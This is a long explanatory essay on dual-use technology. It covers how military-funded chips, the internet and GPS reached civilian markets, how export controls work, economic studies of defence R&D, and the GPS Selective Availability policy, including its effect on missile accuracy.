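# How military-funded robotics, navigation, drones and AI reached civilian use, and what that implies for controlling AI

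## How technology moves between armed forces and civilian markets

Dual-use technology is technology with both civilian and military uses. Satellite navigation, the internet and the integrated circuit got their start from military funding or customers, and armed forces also buy trucks, drones and artificial intelligence (AI) that companies developed for the public. Governments have long tried to influence this exchange by funding research they want and banning sales to rivals. How well a ban works depends a good deal on how the technology reached the market and who controls its supply when the ban takes effect.

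*A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), a study for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, found that different groups defined "dual-use" to suit their own positions. One useful definition in the survey separates technologies, processes and products. Imaging sensors are a dual-use technology because both surveillance systems and home video cameras need them. Soldering is a dual-use process, and an aircraft engine can be a dual-use product. At the most general level, nearly every important modern technology is dual-use, so a rule against exporting "dual-use technology" would cover almost everything. Workable export rules have to name particular products and performance levels.

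Spin-off is the move of a technology from military funding or use into civilian products. Kozaryn (2000), in *All Benefit From DoD-Industrial Dual-Use Partnerships*, lists digital watches and graphite tennis racquets among the results. Spin-on is the move of a civilian technology into military use. The US Air Force's KC-10 tanker, for example, is a modified DC-10 airliner. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users, firms or countries, regardless of who first paid for it. American companies led the early market in memory chips, but by 1986 Japanese firms made more than 80 percent of world sales of the main type, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021).

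### Five channels from military money to civilian products

The simplest channel is the research contract, in which an armed service pays a firm or university to solve a military problem and the contractor uses what it learned in other work. This route can be indirect, as it was for electronics in the 1950s. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND history of the government's role in microelectronics, describes several rival programmes to shrink circuits. The Navy's Tinkertoy project, which automated the assembly of small circuit modules, cost about $5 million between 1950 and 1953. The Army spent $26 million on its own modules between 1957 and 1963, while the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", solid blocks of material that would perform a circuit's function without having parts that corresponded to its individual components.

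The integrated circuit, which combines transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor, did not fit any of these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working version in 1958 without government funding, though he knew the government was interested. The Air Force then awarded a $1.15 million contract to develop silicon circuits for specific functions. The Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a service history from the mid-1960s, attributes the technology's "birth and explosive growth" to Defense Department policy, Air Force management and a spirited response from industry. Slomovic's chronology supports the claim about growth much better than the claim about birth.

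Growth came largely through a second channel, early purchases. A new product is often too expensive for civilian buyers, and it stays expensive while output is small. In chip-making, each silicon wafer holds several hundred copies of a circuit, some of them faulty. As a factory gains experience, fewer circuits are faulty, and each working one costs less to make. A customer willing to pay the high initial price supports manufacturers while their costs are highest.

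The Air Force had good reason to be that customer. Its B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17, and failures in parts and connections threatened even routine operations. The historian Leslie Berlin, in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), describes a department "willing to pay almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit". Civilian buyers held back. The first integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, did not use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers.

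Two government decisions broke the deadlock. In 1962 NASA, the civilian space agency, announced that its prototype Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a long-range nuclear missile. Texas Instruments won a contract that year to design custom circuits for the missile (22 or 13, according to different entries in the Computer History Museum's records). Apollo used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, and by 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer. In November 1965, *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* in Electronics World listed a simple Fairchild logic circuit at 99 cents.

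Those two prices exaggerate the fall, because they are for different parts and military buyers demanded much stricter testing. They also don't separate Minuteman's effect from Apollo's, or from improvements that manufacturers would have made anyway. Sales figures are firmer evidence of how the military's position in the market changed. Federal purchases, including those for NASA and other agencies, made up 48 percent of American semiconductor shipments by value in 1960, 28 percent in 1965 and 12 percent in 1977. In current dollars, federal purchases roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977, while sales to everyone else grew about fourteenfold. Intel invented the microprocessor in 1971 in response to demand from makers of electronic calculators.

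The third channel is the prize contest, in which a sponsor announces a task and pays only whoever does it first or best. This attracts people who would never bid for a defence contract. In 1714, Britain's Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison responded with an accurate sea clock, which merchant ships as well as the navy eventually used. DARPA also offered prizes in its races between driverless vehicles. Losing teams get no money, but they keep their machines and what they learned, so the benefit to industry can exceed the prize.

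Sometimes the military builds infrastructure and then opens it to the public, as it did with the satellite navigation system GPS. The internet grew out of a network paid for by DARPA, then named ARPA. From 1969 that network linked computers at universities and research contractors, largely so that researchers could share machines, and civilian agencies and companies later built on its technical standards. Kozaryn oversimplifies this history by tracing the internet to a military need to send messages around the world. Firms that use this fourth channel need no military contract, and each additional user adds little or nothing to the cost. How much control remains depends on what was opened, because the operator of a satellite signal can alter it or switch it off, but nobody can recall a published standard.

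Finally, technology moves when people change employers. Engineers take unwritten knowledge from a project to their next job. Robert Noyce was working at Fairchild in 1959 when he filed a patent for an integrated circuit suited to mass production, and Fairchild's circuits went into Apollo and other aerospace computers. In 1968 he co-founded Intel, which released a microprocessor in 1971. Contracts and purchase orders don't record this kind of transfer, so it is hard to measure, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to restrict where people work.

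### Who pays for research, and why it matters

All five channels mattered more when the government paid for most research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government funded 65 percent of American research and development (R&D) in 1960 and business funded 33 percent. The estimates for 2024 in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) work out to 19 percent for the federal government and 75 percent for business. The defence figures for 2024 come from the same Center's *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*.

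| Share | 1960 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal share of US R&D | 65% | 19% |
| Business share of US R&D | 33% | 75% |
| Defence share of federal R&D | 81% | 53% |
| Defence share of all US R&D | about half | about 10% |

The last row is approximate because it combines separate series on spending and budgets. The 1960 figure is between 45 and 53 percent depending on the series, but the drop since then is clearly large. The drop is even larger as a share of global R&D, where American defence R&D fell from 36 percent in 1960 to 3.1 percent in 2019.

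Federal R&D funding in 2024 was more than two and a half times its 1960 level after adjustment for inflation, but business funding grew much faster. Business R&D funding rose from under 1 percent of gross domestic product throughout the 1960s to 2.54 percent in 2024, while federal funding fell from a peak of 1.86 percent in 1964 to 0.63 percent. American businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. That is nearly two thirds of the whole federal defence R&D budget for that year.

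A government that funds research can set terms in the contract, such as who may see the results and whether anyone may publish them. It can get much the same control if it buys half an industry's output, by threatening to take its orders elsewhere. Slomovic's history shows how this buying leverage over chipmakers declined. Military chips had to withstand wider ranges of temperature and radiation than commercial ones, and their makers had to keep supplying them for the whole life of a weapon, in quantities that were hard to predict. Once commercial demand grew rapidly, many firms lost interest in military orders. In 1979 the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for its own needs, and the cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988.

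When contracts give a government little influence over a company, it can still use the law. A legal restriction can bind a company that has never received defence funding. But it may also reduce that company's civilian sales, which gives the company a reason to lobby against it, and it does not bind foreign competitors outside the law's reach. There are now more of these competitors. The United States accounted for 69 percent of world R&D spending in 1960 and 30 percent in 2019, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics estimates that China passed it in 2024, spending $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion. A buyer turned away by an American supplier therefore has more alternatives. The main exception is a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers make and that others cannot easily replace. A chokepoint can give a government great leverage even if private companies paid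 for all the research.

### How export controls work

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission, called a licence, before a listed item, software, technical knowledge or service goes to certain foreign recipients. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use goods, which it lists on the Commerce Control List.

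Munitions rules require a licence to export to almost any country, including most allies, and they generally still cover a controlled part after a manufacturer builds it into a larger civilian product. Under dual-use rules, whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the purpose.

A company with a foreign order for thermal cameras first looks for the camera on the Commerce list, whose entries define items by measurable properties such as resolution and frame rate and give the reasons for control. It compares those reasons with a chart of countries, since the same camera may need a licence for one country but not another. Then it checks whether the government has restricted sales to this buyer, and asks what the buyer will use the camera for. A sale linked to certain weapons programmes can require a licence even if the goods appear on no list. If the sale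 needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, which consults other departments and may approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

Technical thresholds make such a system predictable, but they become outdated. A performance level that only armies could afford when officials wrote the rule may appear in a consumer product some years later. Until officials revise the list, exporters need licences for goods that foreign rivals already sell.

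American law also treats the release of controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. A chip company that explains a controlled manufacturing process to a visiting engineer at its plant in Texas may need the same licence as it would to send the documents abroad. The rule does not cover permanent residents or published research. It still affects a large part of the technical workforce. Temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of the doctorates in computer and information sciences that American universities awarded in 2024.

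Export controls achieve little if another country sells the same product. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Its explicit purpose was to keep military and strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Any of its seventeen members could veto another's proposed sale of a listed item. COCOM dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it.

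Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, show that the Wassenaar Arrangement is much looser than COCOM, which it succeeded. It names no target countries, and its members include both Russia and Ukraine. China was still outside in 2019. Members agree on common lists, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale, and other members can no longer veto it as they could under COCOM. The lists change only by consensus, so any member can block an update, including Russia, even though COCOM was created to keep technology from the Soviet Union. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, report accusations that Russia has done so. Governments that want a new control quickly therefore have reason to act alone or with a few like-minded suppliers, but a country outside the group may then make the sale instead.

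### Objects, knowledge and services

Export rules cover very different kinds of things, and the kind affects how long a control can last. Physical objects have to be made one at a time and shipped to the buyer, so inspectors can count them and sometimes stop them at a port. Control weakens after the sale because the owner can resell them. Still, a foreign laboratory that obtained one circuit from a Minuteman missile would have needed a factory to produce more.

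Knowledge is very easy to copy, so a single leak can permanently defeat a control. But written knowledge is not always enough to build a technology. At a conference in Washington in 1952, the British radar engineer G. W. A. Dummer described electronic equipment in a solid block with no connecting wires. Anyone could take up the idea, but six years passed before Kilby made a working circuit of that kind. Engineers had lacked the practical skill to make these devices. That kind of skill spreads more slowly than documents, and often only when people move.

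The weights of a trained AI model, the learned numbers that make it up, do not fit neatly into either group. People can copy them as easily as a document, but anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without understanding how it works, just as a driver can use a car.

With a service, the supplier keeps the machine and lets customers use it remotely. Rented computing power and AI models that answer questions over the internet both work this way. The supplier can refuse a customer, monitor use and cut off access later, which is not possible with an object already sold or a file already copied. These controls depend on knowing who the customer is. Export law was developed for shipments and has been slow to deal with services. The munitions rules do cover military assistance such as training a foreign force, but for dual-use goods BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing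 power over the internet was not in itself an export of the computer. A customer abroad could therefore rent time on a machine that the same rules would have prevented the supplier from shipping to them.

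## What statistical studies find about the civilian effects of defence research

A government that cuts or restricts defence research may also lose civilian benefits, so it matters how large those benefits usually are. Famous examples don't show this, because people remember the programmes that succeeded. Lists of spin-offs leave out failures such as the Navy's Tinkertoy modules and the Air Force's molecular electronics, so they can't show whether one defence project in three led to a civilian product or only one in three hundred.

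Governments tend to fund fields that already look promising, so when a funded field later does well, the money may have helped, or the field may have been about to grow anyway. Public money can also replace private money. If the Air Force pays an aircraft maker for research that the firm would otherwise have paid for itself, the total amount of research stays the same. Economists call this crowding out. In the opposite case, crowding in, public funding leads firms to spend more of their own money.

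Researchers try to separate the effect of funding from the prospects of the field by looking for changes in funding that happened for unrelated reasons. Many of these changes come from wars and foreign threats, and some, on a much smaller scale, come from the scoring rules of grant competitions.

### Private research at home and abroad

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, compared privately funded R&D with earlier government funding, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France. Because overall government funding may follow an industry's prospects, they relied on changes in predicted defence R&D. Such a prediction usually divides a country's total defence research budget among industries according to their customary shares. If the total rises after a terrorist attack, the method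 predicts a large increase for aerospace and almost none for food processing, whatever officials think of either industry's commercial prospects. Economists call such a predictor an instrumental variable.

Both datasets showed crowding in. On average, a 10 percent rise in government-financed R&D led to a further 5 to 6 percent rise in privately funded R&D. The estimate in an earlier 2019 draft was 4.3 percent, according to a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF (2019).

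The percentages can amount to large sums. In an industry where the government spends $200 million a year on research and firms spend $800 million, an extra $20 million of public money would lead firms to spend another $40 million to $48 million if the average held. The increase would be much smaller in an industry where the government already paid for most of the research.

Higher spending doesn't guarantee more useful research, since some of it may go on higher pay for the same engineers. But Moretti and colleagues also found that the private R&D prompted by defence funding raised productivity. A harder problem is that privately funded research need not be civilian. A contractor may spend its own money developing a radar in the hope of winning the next radar order, and that spending also counts as private R&D.

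When one country's government put more money into an industry, private R&D also rose in the same industry in other countries. Foreign firms may have learned from the funded work, or they may have spent more to keep up with subsidised competitors. Only learning from the work would be diffusion of the technology. The finding comes from OECD countries, which include many American allies but neither China nor Russia. These countries mostly trade and share research freely, so the finding is weak evidence of how much knowledge crosses borders when a government tries to stop it.

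### Productivity across the whole economy

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) found much weaker evidence of a lasting benefit from defence research. The working paper, revised in December 2025, covers the whole American economy from 1948 to 2021. Its analysis starts from appropriations, Congress's decisions to provide money, because the spending often comes years later and firms may react before it arrives.

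They identified 257 large changes in R&D appropriations at five agencies, then read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each one happened. They set aside 46 changes that policymakers had made in response to short-term economic conditions, such as extra health research in a stimulus package. Most of the rest had long-term aims, such as closing a supposed ballistic missile gap with the Soviet Union. For these, they estimated how total factor productivity changed over the following 15 years. Total factor productivity is how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital.

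Non-defence research had a clear but slow effect on productivity. A funding increase large enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of R&D by 1 percent did little for several years, but had raised productivity about 0.2 percent by the end of the period. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate a return of 140 to 210 percent on non-defence R&D over the postwar decades.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's main estimates show productivity rising between about the second and eighth years after an increase in defence research, then falling back. They found no lasting gain within 15 years. The defence estimates are very imprecise and vary considerably with the statistical method, and Fieldhouse and Mertens call them inconclusive. There could be a lasting benefit that their data cannot detect.

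They suggest several reasons why defence research might do less for civilian industry. Armed forces keep much of it secret, and Gross has studied wartime orders that stopped inventors from publishing patents. The type of work also differs. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar of defence R&D went to development, which turns existing knowledge into a particular product, and a component designed for one missile may have no other use. For non-defence R&D, up to 32 cents of each extra dollar went to basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind. Finally, the civilian benefits of defence research may take longer than 15 years to appear.

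Privately funded R&D capital followed a similar path. For each extra dollar of defence R&D capital, it rose by as much as 85 cents after about five years, but later fell by as much as 88 cents. The early rise fits the crowding-in that Moretti and colleagues found, but their work gives no reason to expect the later fall.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study can measure. If a defence boom draws engineers out of medical electronics and into radar, a comparison of industries will show the growth in radar but may not subtract the loss in medical electronics. National figures include both, but they have a serious weakness: the United States has had only a handful of large defence build-ups since 1948, and many other things changed during each one. Moretti and colleagues therefore have better evidence that firms respond to defence funding, while Fieldhouse and Mertens study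 the more relevant question of how it affects the whole country, but their answer is less certain. Other national studies are more favourable. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite Antolin-Diaz and Surico, who found that increases in military spending raised productivity in the long run because more government money went to R&D.

The line between defence and non-defence research also depends partly on how agencies are classified. NASA counts as a civilian agency, though it grew out of Cold War rivalry, and it received the largest part of the increases in non-defence funding. When Fieldhouse and Mertens removed NASA from the data, the estimated gain in productivity stayed at about 0.2 percent but became much more uncertain. The estimate was about the same when they used NASA's funding alone. So a large engineering programme with a strategic purpose can apparently benefit industry when the agency running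 it tries to share the results, as NASA did.

### Wartime research and technology clusters

Studies of research from the Second World War can trace its effects over a longer period. The US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities and spent about $7.4 billion in today's money, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). That more than doubled what the government had previously spent on scientific research. Officials chose projects to win the war, so they had little reason to consider which American counties would suit an electronics industry decades later.

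*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traces the inventions that came out of these contracts and follows, over decades, the places and technologies involved. It finds that wartime research set off the growth of technology clusters, which are areas where firms, universities and skilled workers in one field gather. It also finds that high-tech employment and new businesses grew with these clusters, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

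The figures in NBER's summary come from a 2020 draft. Patenting surged during the war in the places and fields with the most OSRD funding, returned to its earlier level when the war ended, and then began a long rise. By 1970, American patenting in the technologies OSRD had supported was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France. Counties with twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s had 60 to 65 percent more employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

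A study that stopped in 1950 would have missed most of this, so the 15-year limit in Fieldhouse and Mertens' estimates looks more important. Gross and Sampat explain the delay mainly by agglomeration, the tendency of firms and workers to settle where others in their field already are, which can keep an early lead growing after the original contracts end.

Gross and Sampat have strong evidence that a very large research effort can change where and what a country invents, but the wartime results don't show how much of that a 10 percent increase in a peacetime defence budget would achieve. According to NBER, the postwar growth was concentrated in counties that had already patented heavily in the same fields before the war, so the contracts enlarged existing strengths more than they created new ones. Some of the growth probably also came from the military's Cold War purchases of electronics.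 Britain and France are imperfect comparisons because they came out of the war in much worse condition than the United States.

### How the terms of an award change its effect

Studies of national budgets largely ignore differences in how defence research money is spent. A change in the US Air Force's awards for small businesses let researchers compare two ways of spending it. In its "Conventional" competitions, the Air Force asks for something specific, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added "Open" competitions, in which firms may propose any technology they think the Air Force could use.

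The scoring is the same in both. Three evaluators mark each proposal independently, the Air Force adds up their marks, and the highest-scoring firms win until the money runs out. A firm just above the cutoff is probably very similar to one just below it, but only the first gets an award. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, used this cutoff to estimate how winning affects a firm, a method called regression discontinuity design. Their main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards before. They followed the firms until January 2023.

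The table gives the change in a firm's chance of each outcome after winning, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the small-business programme | +11.4 | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 | No effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 | Lower, but only weakly significant |
| Further small-business awards | No effect | Higher, but only weakly significant |

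These effects are large for such small awards. Only 9.2 percent of all firms in the sample raised venture capital after the competition, and a first Open award is worth about $50,000, compared with $150,000 for a Conventional one. Howell and colleagues think much of an award's value comes from access to a customer. A winning firm can show investors that the Air Force is interested in a product the firm was already developing for private buyers, and it has a chance of much larger contracts later. Conventional winners seem more likely to return for another small award, a pattern they call lock-in.

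The confidence intervals are wide, so the true effect of an Open award on later contracts could be well above or below 11.4 points. The difference between the two types of competition is more certain. It remained when Howell and colleagues changed the statistical model. Conventional awards also had no positive effect on contracts, venture capital or patents before 2018, so the difference is unlikely to have arisen because Open competitions drew away the best projects.

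Open competitions attracted different applicants, including more firms with venture capital, and these firms might have gained more from any award, however the competition was worded. To check this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before they tried an Open one. Winning an Open award raised these firms' chance of a later defence contract by 15.1 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was too uncertain to support a conclusion once they allowed for differences between firms. Within the Conventional programme, winners of the more broadly worded competitions later patented more than winners of the narrow ones. The contract and patent results suggest that the freedom to propose an idea matters in itself.

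The best-known winner is Anduril, a company founded in 2017 that makes military hardware and software. Its first US government contract was an Open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in further military contracts. Anduril alone would only add to what Howell and colleagues call the "surfeit of anecdotes" about military research, but it also shows that their measures may count some military gains as civilian. They treat venture capital and patents as signs of commercial innovation, and Anduril's investors were funding weapons and surveillance equipment.

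Part of the result seems instead to reflect spin-on, with companies that had civilian products using the programme to reach the military. In a larger sample covering earlier years, an Open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by 9.4 percentage points more than a Conventional award did. The difference was 16.4 points among firms that an investment database did not list under aerospace and defence.

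None of the projects in the programme was secret and all the firms were small, so the results cannot show what happens when a large contractor spends ten years on a classified aircraft. But they offer one explanation for the weak average that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, since much defence R&D is done to a narrow military specification. Howell's earlier study of small-business grants from the Department of Energy is consistent with this explanation. Those grants had strong positive effects, and the department described its topics much more broadly and gave more of its awards to newcomers.

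### Benefits and harms outside the data

*Guns and butter*, an article from MIT's Security Studies Program, argues that nobody had systematically defined or measured the movement of technology between the military and civilian sectors. These four studies don't fully answer that criticism, because they measure research spending, patents, investment, jobs and productivity, all of which can rise without any particular technology moving between the sectors. These measures can also miss real benefits, such as a free navigation signal that helps a hiker get home but adds nothing to business productivity.

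None of the four includes a measure of harm from misuse. A patent on a drone component counts the same whether the component is used in a crop sprayer or a bomb, and a firm's sales raise measured output even if some of its customers are criminals. The finding on cross-border spillovers has the same gap. Extra research in a foreign industry may lead to better medical scanners or to better radar for an army that later becomes hostile, and the R&D figures do not separate the two.

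These studies are of limited use in deciding on controls because they estimate the effects of increased government research funding. An export ban cuts off foreign buyers and a secrecy order restricts who can read the research, and the loss from either could be larger or smaller than the gain from funding. Harm may also come mainly from rare events. One leaked design could give a hostile state a much better missile, for example, and decades of data on average productivity may not include a comparable case.

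## Satellite navigation: a military signal opened to everyone

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a good case for studying how much control a government keeps over a single technology once civilians depend on it, which national averages can't show. The US Defense Department built GPS for troops and weapons and still runs the satellites, but anyone can use the signal without asking. By the mid-1990s the system had cost $8 billion to $10 billion, depending on what one counts. From 1990 to 2000 the department deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, hoping to give the public a useful service while denying hostile armies the most accurate signal.

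### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix its latitude, longitude and altitude if its own clock were perfect. But an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres, and ordinary receivers have cheap clocks. For each satellite, then:

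measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × error of the receiver's clock)

Four satellites give the receiver four such equations, which it can solve together for its three coordinates and its clock error.

A GPS receiver transmits nothing. Armed forces wanted this because a soldier who sends out a signal can give away his position. It also means that any number of people can use GPS at once, and the operator can't identify or charge them. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House, describes a commercial system of the 1980s in which customers of the Geostar company exchanged signals with a central site. The site calculated their positions, so the company could have cut off any one of them. The designers of GPS considered both customer transmissions and central calculation unacceptable in combat. The military requirement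 that receivers not transmit therefore made GPS very hard to restrict to approved users.

The designers had the satellites broadcast two signals. The civilian one uses a short published code of 1,023 bits, called the C/A code. The military one uses a code of about six trillion bits, which the Defense Department has encrypted almost continuously since January 1994, so a receiver needs a secret key to use it. Encryption also makes it very difficult for an enemy to broadcast a convincing fake. The satellites sent the military code on two frequencies but the civilian code on only one. Comparing two frequencies lets a receiver correct for the delay in the ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. Military receivers normally relied on the civilian signal too, finding its short code first and using it to locate their place in the long one.

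### Did a shot-down airliner open GPS to civilians?

On 1 September 1983 the Soviet military shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. According to a popular account, repeated in Nextgov's *How a 1983 Plane Crash Helped Speed Up Civilian Use of GPS* (2014), the disaster led the Reagan administration to speed up civilian access. The White House responded on 16 September with a statement offering GPS to civilian aircraft "when it becomes operational in 1988" (Reagan Library, 1983). Pace and colleagues call this the first official American statement on civilian use.

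Earlier documents contradict them. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* quotes the April 1973 memorandum in which Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements ordered the programme and wrote that "civil user needs should be considered" in designing the satellites' equipment. The programme's July 1974 management plan provided for an unencrypted signal for "both the military and civil user".

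By the late 1970s the dispute was about accuracy. Until mid-1978 people widely assumed that the Defense Department would always allow free civil access, according to *Should NAVSTAR Be Used for Civil Navigation?* (1979), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress (NAVSTAR was an early name for GPS). GAO wanted the government to guarantee civilians the high-accuracy signals except in war or an emergency. The department answered in April 1981 with a public notice, quoted in McLaughlin's *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (1997), that offered the whole world a signal accurate to about 200 metres and left open the possibility of improving it later. Non-military receivers were on the market at least a year before the airliner was lost, according to GPS Declassified's *Richard Debunks GPS Myth on History Rage Podcast*.

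The department had also seen civilians adopt a military system that it had not planned for them to use. The Navy had built an earlier satellite system, Transit, so that missile submarines could check their positions, and had coded its signals to prevent unauthorised use. Civilian pressure led to the release of the codes in 1967. By 1983 Transit had nearly 39,000 users, of whom only 800 were military.

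The 1983 statement put a president's name to the offer and addressed it to foreign airlines, which made it harder to withdraw, but there is little sign that it brought the civilian service any sooner. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 delayed satellite launches by two years, and the department did not declare the civilian service operational until December 1993. Airlines had firmer promises by then. In 1991 the United States offered the civilian signal free for at least ten years, and in 1992 it promised at least six years' notice before ending the service.

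### The deliberate error

On 25 March 1990, the Defense Department switched on Selective Availability, which deliberately degraded the civilian signal. It made the satellites' clocks wander unpredictably and added false information to their orbital data. Only military receivers with the right keys could remove these errors. The horizontal accuracy of civilian receivers fell to about 100 metres, meaning roughly 95 percent of their fixes were within that distance of the true position.

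*The Global Positioning System* (1995), a National Research Council report that Congress requested, lists the errors needed to calculate the size of the effect. Each figure is a typical error in the measured distance to one satellite.

| Source of error | Typical size (metres) | Size squared |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 576.00 |
| Delay in the ionosphere | 7.0 | 49.00 |
| Satellite clock and orbit data | 3.6 | 12.96 |
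| Noise in the receiver | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Delay in the lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The usual way to combine these errors is to add their squares and take the square root. A simple sum would exaggerate the total, because the errors are independent and often partly cancel. With Selective Availability, the squares add up to 642.14, which gives a total error of 25.3 metres. Without it, they add up to 66.14, which gives 8.1 metres.

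Two more steps turn an error in distance into an error on the map. The first multiplies it by a factor for the satellites' positions, because satellites bunched together in the sky give a less certain fix. The Council used a typical value of 2.0. The second step doubles the result so that it covers about 95 percent of fixes. This gives 2 × 2.0 × 25.3, or about 101 metres, with the deliberate error and about 32.5 metres without it.

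In practice the difference was larger. The Council noted that recent measurements had shown accuracy of 5 to 10 metres with Selective Availability off, depending on the ionosphere and the receiver. The deliberate error also made faulty satellites harder to detect. An aircraft's receiver can check satellites against one another if enough are in view, but a 25-metre error in every distance can hide a fault. The Council estimated that, with 21 satellites working, this check would be available during one common type of landing approach 81 percent of the time with Selective Availability and 91 percent without it.

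### How civilians cancelled it

Selective Availability's basic weakness was that it gave every civilian receiver in an area nearly the same error. Differential GPS exploits this by placing a receiver at a precisely surveyed point. This station calculates its true distance to each satellite and compares that with the distance it measures by GPS. If the measured distance to one satellite is 30 metres too long, the station broadcasts a correction of minus 30 metres for that satellite. A nearby ship applies the corrections for each satellite to its own measurements before calculating its position.

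The method also removes much of the natural error caused by the atmosphere and the satellite clocks. According to Pace and colleagues, it typically left an error of 1 to 5 metres when the ship was within about 100 to 200 kilometres of the station. The correction is less accurate for more distant users because they receive the satellite signals from a different angle and through different air.

Corrections also go out of date as the deliberate error changes. The Council assumed that this error typically accelerated at 0.004 metres per second squared. At that rate, a correction is off by 0.2 metres after ten seconds (½ × 0.004 × 10²), so a user who could tolerate only that much error from an old correction needed a new one every ten seconds. Without Selective Availability, corrections could be about a hundred times less frequent. The policy therefore made differential GPS harder to run but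 did not come close to preventing it.

Surveyors were using differential methods by the late 1980s, and private firms soon sold corrections to subscribers. One of them, John E. Chance and Associates, had ten American stations, sent its corrections by satellite and claimed an accuracy of about 40 centimetres for a moving receiver. In January 1996 the US Coast Guard declared its own free service for harbours operational. The service removed an error that another part of the American government was deliberately adding to the signal. The Coast Guard had designed it to be accurate within 10 metres, and the prototypes came close to 1 metre.

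McLaughlin, a naval officer writing at a military staff college, thought this made some sense because a free government service would discourage private competitors, and the government could shut it down in a crisis. But he also pointed out that Selective Availability had created most of the demand for corrections. Civilian users bore the cost, since a receiver equipped for differential GPS cost several hundred dollars more than a basic one and private corrections required a subscription.

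### What the degradation did to missiles

The strongest reason for degrading the signal was to prevent its use in weapons. Pace and colleagues estimated how much GPS would help the Scud B, a Soviet missile with a range of 300 kilometres that many poorer countries owned. Without GPS, half of these missiles would land within 730 metres of the target. GPS would improve that accuracy by about 20 percent, with almost no difference between the degraded signal and the much more accurate differential one. Most of the remaining error came from imprecise engine shutdown and from wind and air density on the way down, which better navigation could not correct. The results for North Korea's No Dong 1 were similar.

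The deliberate error did matter for a more advanced missile. Pace and colleagues modelled one with a range of 600 kilometres, better engine control and a separating warhead. They estimated that an error of one metre per second in its speed at engine shutdown would move the point of impact by up to 500 metres. The degraded signal measured speed to within about 0.3 metres per second, equivalent to a miss of up to 150 metres, and the undegraded signal to within about 0.1, or 50 metres. Combining each of these with the 150 metres they assumed for all other errors, by the same root-sum-of-squares method, gives totals close to their own estimates of 215 metres with the degraded signal and 160 with the undegraded one. They estimated 600 metres for the same missile without GPS, so even the degraded signal provided most of the improvement.

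Cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, worried them more. A cruise missile without GPS usually relies on motion sensors whose errors grow during the flight, while GPS error stays the same over any distance. Selective Availability could protect small, hardened targets from GPS-guided cruise missiles quite well. It made little difference to attacks on large or soft targets, and differential GPS could remove whatever protection it gave.

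Defense Department officials knew about differential GPS, but replied that an enemy was more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy local correction stations. They also feared that if civilians came to rely on a better signal in peacetime, no president would want to degrade it again in a crisis. This last argument was reasonable, because a control is harder to use once civilians depend on what it restricts. The National Research Council found the other arguments less convincing. It reasoned that an enemy capable of building a GPS-guided weapon could probably also set up a correction station, which took less than an hour to install and could send very brief, low-power signals, and that an accuracy of 100 metres was already enough to terrorise a city.

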